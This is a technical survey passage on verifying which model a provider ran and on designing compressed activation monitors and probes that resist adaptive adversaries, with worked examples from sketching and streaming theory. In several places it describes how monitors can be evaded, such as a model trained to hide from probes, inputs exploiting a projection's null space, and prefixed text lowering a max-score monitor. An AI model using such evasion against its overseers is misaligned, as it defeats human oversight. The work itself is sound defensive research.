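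### Sampling requests instead of parts

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) hides from the model provider which requests the auditor will check. The provider commits to a reference version of its model. With every answer, it sends a commitment to the model's logits, the scores used to choose each token. The auditor sends queries that look like any customer's and reveals itself only after receiving the answer and the commitment. The provider then has to prove how far its logits were from those of the reference model.

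Repeated audits can catch a cheating provider even if each audit is unreliable. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit detects a cheated answer only 1% of the time, about 3,000 audits will catch the provider with 95% probability. In tests, audits detected 1.3% to 10.3% of answers computed with 8-bit arithmetic and 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model. Guo and colleagues put the false positive rate below one in 100,000, extrapolating from a few thousand requests. Recording and committing slowed the service by at most 1%. Proving an answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, which is practical because so few answers need proof.

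The method assumes that the provider cheats often to save money. If the provider cheated on one request in a million, the same calculation would require about 300 million audits.

### Which model ran, and whether it did harm

A matching fingerprint is good evidence that the claimed model computes these activations when given this text, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes such methods as proofs that someone can reconstruct the record, because a provider could write any text and compute matching fingerprints afterwards.

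Token-DiFR, a second method by Karvonen and colleagues, narrows this gap. The provider and verifier share the seed for randomly choosing tokens, so the verifier can repeat each choice. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. Text from another source would match far less often, as long as the provider can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one.

These checks detect only departures from the registered model, so they don't test whether the activity was harmless. If a customer asks the claimed model for help with an attack and the model complies, every fingerprint will match, because the verifier's trusted copy computes the same activations. The fingerprints will also match if training has taught the model to hide something from its probes, because the trusted copy will hide it too.

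The fingerprints are also poorly suited to a later search. An estimate of an activation's component along a probe's direction, made from 8 random measurements, has a standard deviation of about 0.35 times the activation's length, which would hide most signals. TOPLOC keeps 128 entries and omits thousands of others that a probe would need.

### Replaying old events with new probes

The 1.6 gigabytes of text are better material for a search. A model's activations depend only on its weights and input, apart from rounding, so a provider that keeps both can recompute every activation at every layer. The weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the provider stores them only once. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. At that price, replaying all 410 million tokens would cost somewhat over a thousand dollars. The actual cost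 would probably be lower, since reading finished text is cheaper than generating it.

The provider must store the exact tokens the model received, including hidden instructions, search results and images. When Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, two diverged from the reference, probably in large part because they used an older template for the user's messages. A verifier also needs the sampling seeds to check the choice of words. Unlike activations, tokens and seeds are exact, so the provider can commit to them with an ordinary hash, and a replay that starts from the recorded tokens can't drift into different text.

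Rounding can still change how a probe classifies events near the threshold, so developers should set the threshold using replayed activations. Exact replay requires more records, and Cankaya and colleagues list the software versions, how the work was split across processors, and which requests the provider processed together. Batching matters especially for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, because other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks are used. With the same hardware, software and batch size, many but not all systems already reproduce results bit for bit. In Lim and Yong's tests of their integer version of TinyLlama, 4 of 20 repeated runs on the same graphics processor produced different tokens.

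A log is useful only if it is complete. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices on a data centre's cables that hash everything going in and out. The auditor would receive only the hashes, and the operator would have to produce the matching data on request, so it couldn't leave out an event without being detected. A secure facility would run the checks on the plain text without showing that text to the auditor. The hardware has not yet been built, and the design assumes that no data leaves by another route.

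A probe trained after an event has a clear advantage over the one running at the time, because nobody could have adjusted the event's prompts, or the weights that processed them, in response to the new probe's outputs. But it lacks the guarantee of a fresh random projection. Retraining on similar examples barely changes a probe's direction, so a model that had learned to evade the old probe would largely evade the new one too. Developers would do better to train on new kinds of examples, probe other layers, or use non-linear classifiers, all of which full replay allows.

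Developers would also have to review false alarms. A probe with a false positive rate of 0.1% flags about 100 of 100,000 harmless queries, so trying twenty such probes on the same log could produce up to 2,000 false alarms. Because replay happens long after the answers have gone out, developers have time to review the flags but can't prevent any harm those answers caused.

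## Monitors designed to withstand every input in a class

A monitor that is robust by design answers correctly on every input in a stated class, even if whoever chose the input knows the whole matrix. Secret keys, fresh randomness and late challenges, by contrast, work only if whoever chooses the input lacks some information at the time. Robustness by design usually comes with lower accuracy, or with no guarantee for inputs outside the class.

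### One matrix for all sparse vectors

A vector is s-sparse if at most s of its entries are non-zero. If a 1-sparse vector has the non-zero value a in position j, the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4) gives it the sketch (a, ja), and dividing the second number by the first gives the position. For example, the sketch of (0, 0, 7, 0) is (7, 21), and 21/7 = 3. This works for every such vector, so knowing the matrix doesn't help anyone find one on which it fails.

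In general, two s-sparse vectors can share a sketch only if their difference, which has at most 2s non-zero entries, lies in the null space. A matrix therefore separates all s-sparse vectors if every non-zero vector in its null space has more than 2s non-zero entries. The guarantee does not cover vectors with more than s non-zero entries. For example, the vector (1, 0, 1, 0) has the sketch (2, 4), but the method would report (0, 2, 0, 0), which has the same sketch.

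Real data is rarely exactly sparse, so compressed sensing limits the error by the size of the tail, which is what remains of x after its s largest entries are set to zero. Hardt and Woodruff compare two guarantees for the recovered vector x′, both achievable when the number of rows is s times a power of log n:

- "for all": ‖x − x′‖ ≤ (ε/√s) · (sum of the absolute values in the tail)
- "for each": ‖x − x′‖ ≤ (1 + ε) · (length of the tail)

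Their test case is x = (√n, ±1, …, ±1) with s = 1. For n = 4,096, the first entry is 64 and accounts for half of the squared length. The other entries form the tail, whose absolute values add up to 4,095 but whose length is only 64. Returning the zero vector gives an error of 90.5, the length of x. The "for all" guarantee allows this whenever ε is above 0.022, but the "for each" guarantee with ε = 0.1 allows an error of at most 70.4. To meet the second guarantee, a method must report a first entry of at least about 35 or match the signs of many of the other entries.

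The difference is large for a monitor meant to detect one strong signal among many weak ones. At ε = 0.1, the "for all" guarantee allows a method to miss a first entry as large as about 404, while the "for each" guarantee allows it to miss one no larger than 29.

Keeping the matrix secret doesn't preserve the better guarantee for long. Hardt and Woodruff proved that a linear sketch needs on the order of n/C² rows to keep the error below C times the length of the tail against adaptive queries. A published matrix nearly matches that row count. The absolute values in the tail add up to at most √n times its length, so with s = n/C² and ε = 1, the "for all" bound is at most C times the length of the tail. For n = 4,096 and C = 8, s is 64 and the matrix probably needs several hundred rows. But an error of 8 times the length of the tail would be 512 in the test case, far more than the length of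 the whole vector.

### Whether activations are sparse enough

The usefulness of these guarantees depends on how much of an activation lies in its tail. If an activation had 4,096 normally distributed entries, the 128 largest would hold only about 20% of its squared length, and even the zero vector would satisfy the "for all" bound with s = 128 and ε = 0.25. Ong and colleagues chose the 128 largest entries for TOPLOC because they are stable under rounding, so that choice is not evidence that activations are sparse.

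Another basis may work better. A sparse autoencoder, such as the one Tiwari and colleagues used, describes an activation as

x = Df + e,

where the columns of D are learned directions, f has few non-zero entries and e is the part that the description leaves out. The sketch becomes Ax = (AD)f + Ae, so AD takes the place of the matrix, and D can be public. If 100 features are active at once, separating all possible vectors f takes at least 200 rows, and practical recovery methods need several times more.

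The leftover e counts as tail, and a training process could move a computation into it, so a developer would have to measure e on real traffic and on prompts written to make it large. Nothing forces activations to stay sparse, either. A monitor that sees only an ordinary sketch can't check whether an activation is sparse, because a dense activation may have the same sketch as a sparse one.

### Length estimation when the adversary can read the memory

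Woodruff and Zhou describe a white-box game for algorithms that summarise data as it arrives. In each round the adversary submits an update, and the algorithm processes it, possibly drawing new random bits. The adversary then sees the answer, the algorithm's entire memory and any bits it drew. Any algorithm that estimates length accurately in this game needs memory that grows in proportion to n.

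The proof turns such an algorithm into a way of comparing two lists. Alice has a list u and Bob has a list v, each with n bits, half of them ones. The lists are either equal or differ in at least n/10 places, and Bob has to find out which from a single message sent by Alice. She can send a short hash if randomness and a small chance of error are allowed, but without randomness she needs a number of bits proportional to n.

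If the lists are equal, u + v has squared length 2n. If they differ in d places, it has squared length 2n − d. For n = 4,096 that is 8,192 against at most 7,782, so an estimate within 2% is enough to tell the two cases apart. Alice runs the algorithm on u and sends Bob its memory, and Bob continues with v and reads the estimate. Because the algorithm works even against someone who reads the memory before choosing v, some choice of Alice's random bits must work for every v. Alice can find that choice beforehand and fix it. The protocol then needs no randomness, so the memory she sends must have a number of bits proportional to n.

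This argument rules out only estimates within a particular constant factor, but Woodruff and Zhou report a 2026 proof that covers every constant factor. They also calculate that if the algorithm can hide h random bits, the original lower bound becomes proportional to n/2ʰ. For n = 4,096, twelve hidden bits make the bound trivial, though this doesn't prove that an algorithm with twelve hidden bits would work.

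Unlike the theorems on linear sketches, this one covers non-linear summaries and algorithms that keep drawing new randomness. But it applies only when more data arrives after the algorithm has discarded the earlier data. A monitor with access to the whole activation can still draw a new projection, use it and then publish it, because it will use a different projection on the next activation.

### Adversaries with limited computing power

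Small white-box summaries become possible for some tasks if the adversary can't do unlimited computation. The entries of x must now be integers of limited size, and the monitor stores Ax modulo some number q, where A is random and public. To fool this sketch, someone has to find two permitted inputs with the same sketch. Their difference z is a non-zero vector of small integers with

Az ≡ 0 (mod q).

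Finding such a vector is the Short Integer Solution problem, or SIS. Solutions exist because there are far more inputs than sketches. Elimination quickly finds vectors that A maps to zero, but their entries are spread over the whole range up to q, so they are too large to be the difference of two permitted inputs.

SIS can be used to detect wrong answers in sparse recovery. In the method that Woodruff and Zhou describe, the monitor stores an ordinary sketch and a second one, Hx mod q. The ordinary recovery method proposes a sparse vector y, and the monitor accepts it only if Hy mod q matches the stored value. If the monitor accepted y when x was not sparse, x − y would solve SIS, and the person who chose x could have computed it. In the earlier example, the monitor would use the second sketch to reject (0, 2, 0, 0) as the answer for (1, 0, 1, 0).

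Apart from logarithmic factors, the memory needed is proportional to s, and the guarantee holds against anyone limited to fewer than about nˢ steps. No method could do much better, because a memory that holds s numbers has only about nˢ states, and someone with more time could find two inputs that lead to the same state.

The guarantee for length is too weak to be useful. If x has at most s non-zero entries, the monitor recovers it exactly. Otherwise, the length of x is at least √s, because non-zero integers have absolute value 1 or more, and at most M√n, where M is the largest permitted entry. The estimate can therefore be off by a factor of M√(n/s). With n = 4,096, s = 64 and entries up to 255, this factor is 2,040.

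Arithmetic modulo q also hides the size of a change. Changing one entry of x by 1 adds a random-looking column to the sketch, so a monitor can't read a probe's score from the sketch unless x is sparse enough to recover in full. It also can't compare two activations that differ only by rounding. The sketch is better suited to checking exact integer records, much like the hashes used in commitments.

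Woodruff and Zhou extend the method to matrices of low rank, whose rows are all combinations of a few vectors. The activations from a long conversation might be close to low rank, since Ying and colleagues found that fewer than 100 directions explained most of the variance in their data. But the check tests for exact rank, and rounding errors alone would probably give a matrix of actual activations full rank.

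The number of rows determines how hard SIS is to solve. It is easy with a few dozen rows, and cryptographic schemes use several hundred or more. At that size, a sketch saves a modest amount of space on a single activation. A sketch with 512 rows of 23 bits each takes 1,472 bytes, about a third of the size of a 4,096-entry activation stored as 8-bit integers.

### The hardness assumptions after 2026

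Researchers believe SIS is hard largely because of its link to the shortest vector problem, the problem of finding the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice. Solving SIS for random matrices is at least as hard as approximately solving this problem for every lattice. Woodruff and Zhou's guarantees require either that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the shortest vector well or, more strongly, that solving SIS with k rows takes about 2ᵏ steps.

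Two announcements in 2026 raised the question of whether such assumptions are safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK also uses lattices, but it relies on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices are rotated copies of each other, a different problem from SIS. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said that these don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. One of those standards, the signature scheme ML-DSA, depends on a structured version of SIS, so their statement is good but indirect evidence that SIS is still hard.

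Neither announcement describes an attack on SIS, but Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned papers by Anthropic on lattice cryptography, which they called unrelated to the new weaknesses. A developer would need to check those papers' results before choosing q and the number of rows.

### Limiting how often each element takes part

A fixed sketch can answer far more than k² queries if each query involves only a few of the elements its randomness protects. In *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier*, Cohen and colleagues prove this for the bottom-k sketch, which estimates how many distinct elements a set has. The sketch gives every element a random priority between 0 and 1 and, for any set, keeps only the k lowest. If k = 1,000 and the highest priority it keeps is 0.01, the set has about 100,000 elements.

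An answer can reveal information only about the priorities of elements in the queried set. The total number of queries can therefore be exponential in k, as long as no element appears in more than about k² of them. If the responder keeps no record of earlier queries, accurate answers require a stricter limit of about α⁴k² queries per element, where α is the relative error. With k = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. A responder that keeps records can retire overused elements, and its answers stay accurate until retired elements exceed a fraction α of the sketch.

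This would suit a monitor that counts how many different accounts have sent a suspicious request, since most accounts would appear in few queries. It would not help with projections of raw activations, because nearly every entry of an activation is non-zero and so takes part in every query. In a sparse basis, most features would take part in few queries, but Cohen and colleagues' proof covers only counting, not estimates of length or direction.

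### Streams with insertions and deletions

The streaming algorithms of 2026 avoid the limits on linear sketches by adding new sketches during use. Their main task is to track the squared length of one long vector x while its entries rise and fall. Gribelyuk and colleagues write x = z + q, where z contains everything that arrived before some moment and q everything since. One sketch, A, has run from the beginning. Another, B, starts at that moment with new random bits and processes only q. Expanding the square gives

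‖x‖² = ‖z‖² + 2 z·q + ‖q‖².

If q is unrelated to z, the middle term is small, and the algorithm can add its estimates of the other two. If this sum is badly wrong, q must point partly along z or against it, so q contains information about z. The algorithm uses this information to build an approximation z′ of z, and then estimates ‖x‖² as ‖z − z′‖² + ‖z′ + q‖².

Suppose z = (3, 0) and q = (3, 1). The first estimate is 9 + 10 = 19, but the true value is 37. The multiple of q closest to z is 0.9q = (2.7, 0.9). With this as z′, the estimate becomes 0.9 + 36.1 = 37. The real algorithm has only sketches of these vectors and takes a more cautious step.

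The algorithm uses A to check each estimate, but the check affects the published answer only when the estimate fails. Each failure multiplies ‖z − z′‖² by at most 1 − α². At α = 0.1, about 2,750 failures bring it from 10¹² to below 1, however many answers the algorithm gives in between. A therefore needs to withstand only a few thousand revealing answers. Queries about q pose the same danger to B, so the algorithm protects B in the same way, with sketches that start later still.

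*Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends accurate estimation to the sum of |xᵢ|ᵖ for every p from 0 to 2, where p = 0 gives the number of non-zero entries. It also proves that, for a broad class of norms, an efficient robust algorithm exists exactly when an efficient ordinary linear sketch does.

The first algorithm's memory grew like 1/α⁴. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 1/α², with a computer-checked proof. At α = 0.01, that lowers the factor from 100 million to 10,000, ignoring logarithmic terms. Resisting adaptive inputs now takes almost no more memory than handling inputs fixed in advance.

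None of these algorithms provides a single summary that a monitor could compute for each activation and store. The answer depends on several sketches that started at different times, on the approximation z′ and on the algorithm's earlier mistakes. A verifier can't recompute that state from x alone, and separate copies of a monitor would develop different states. The algorithms reduce memory use but not the amount of data a monitor must read, and a monitor that can read all the entries of an activation can calculate the activation's length directly with n multiplications. The algorithms are more useful for a long-running record, such as how often each of a million features was active across a service in the past hour.

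The November paper does show that a fixed linear sketch with about 1/α² rows can answer about 1/α² adaptive queries, or 100 at α = 0.1, when the responder stores earlier queries. This matches Cohen and Stemmer's attack, which needs about k + α²k² queries against a sketch with k rows. When k is 1/α², both terms equal k, so, ignoring logarithmic factors, a sketch of that size withstands only about as many queries as it has rows.

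### Scores that can't fall when someone adds content

Designers of malware detectors have tried a different kind of guarantee. Many detectors represent an Android app as a set of strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A linear detector adds up one weight per string, so an attacker can add harmless code whose negative weights cancel the evidence of malware. A monotone detector rules this out, because its score f satisfies

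f(S ∪ T) ≥ f(S)

for every set of strings S and every addition T.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built such a detector, MalSets, in *More Is Never Less*. It converts each string in an app into a vector and takes the largest value in each coordinate across the vectors. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights. If an app's strings have the vectors (5, 1) and (2, 3), the maxima are (5, 3). With weights 1 and 0.5, the score is 6.5. Adding a string with the vector (0, 4) raises the score to 7, and no addition can bring it below 6.5, even if the attacker knows every weight.

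The researchers trained detectors on apps that appeared on Google Play in 2021 and tested them on later apps spanning 30 months, updating the detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps. They measured accuracy by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of malware found.

| Type of detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
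| Largest value per coordinate (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |

By adding up to 100 pieces of harmless code per app, an attacker with full access to the model got 96.5% of the detected malware past the unconstrained version of MalSets, but none past the monotone version. That second result is mathematically guaranteed for any number of additions. But the detector still makes many ordinary mistakes, with an F1 of 38.4.

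Without the monotone rule, retraining on attacked apps recovered much of the lost protection. The unconstrained version had an F1 of 36.7 under attack, or 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep its apps from being selected for labelling. The monotone version stayed at 38.4 in both cases. The rule therefore lowers F1 by about ten points when nobody attacks and raises it by about two to eight points when everyone does.

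Accuracy falls because harmless features can no longer lower an app's score. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, it must score at least as high. This problem affected 32% of malware when the detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but only 3% when they used all strings. The rule also doesn't protect against an attacker who removes or rewrites the malicious features or corrupts the training data.

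A similar rule for activations can't cover every possible change. Suppose a monitor's score f satisfies f(x + v) ≥ f(x) for all vectors x and v. Then f(x) = f((x + v) − v) ≥ f(x + v), so f gives every activation the same score. The rule works for apps because adding one string doesn't remove another, whereas adding −v to an activation cancels the addition of v.

A monitor that takes the highest probe score over all tokens can withstand any appended text if the language model reads from left to right. Later tokens don't affect the activations of earlier ones in such a model, so appending text can't lower the highest score. Text placed before a harmful passage can still lower it by changing that passage's activations. Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely in long texts. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 non-overlapping windows of ten tokens, and if each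 had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, about 9% of such prompts would trigger one.

To withstand a training process, a monotone monitor would need features that harmful computation must activate and that nothing else in the model can suppress. Malware detection relies on a similar assumption, that malware needs its malicious code to work. This kind of assumption is doubtful for language models, because there is evidence that some changes to behaviour barely change a probe's score.

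### More rows, or everything for a random share of events

Compressing less is the most direct way to remove a blind spot caused by compression. Each additional independent row of the projection removes one dimension from its null space, so n independent rows leave none. With fewer than n rows, doubling their number doubles the storage and lets a fixed projection withstand at most about four times as many adaptive queries.

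A monitor can instead keep the full activations for a random share of events. The storage for Ong and colleagues' example of 100,000 queries to Llama 3.1 70B is as follows.

| Share of queries kept | One layer | All 80 layers | Harmful queries needed for a 95% chance of keeping at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.7 GB | 0.54 TB | 2,995 |
| 1% | 67 GB | 5.4 TB | 299 |
| 10% | 671 GB | 54 TB | 29 |
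| 100% | 6.7 TB | 537 TB | 1 |

At $20 per terabyte per month, storing the activations of all layers costs about $107 a month for 1% of queries and about $10,700 for all of them. A 64-number projection of one layer for every token would take 52 GB, not much less than that layer's full activations for 1% of queries. A developer can therefore use similar storage to keep partial information about that layer for every query or complete information for 1% of them.

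The random share has no null space to exploit, but it is a poor defence against rare events. If the share is 1%, a single harmful query has a 99% chance of going unrecorded. A probe may also miss a harmful query whose activation was kept. If the probe catches 86% of them, the number of harmful queries needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection rises from 299 to 347.

As with any late challenge, the choice of queries has to stay unpredictable until the activations are fixed. A developer can also keep every query flagged by a monitor that uses less compute, and add a random sample of the rest to estimate what that monitor misses. If careful review of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged queries finds nothing harmful, the share of harmful ones is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows for up to 300 among 100,000 unflagged queries.
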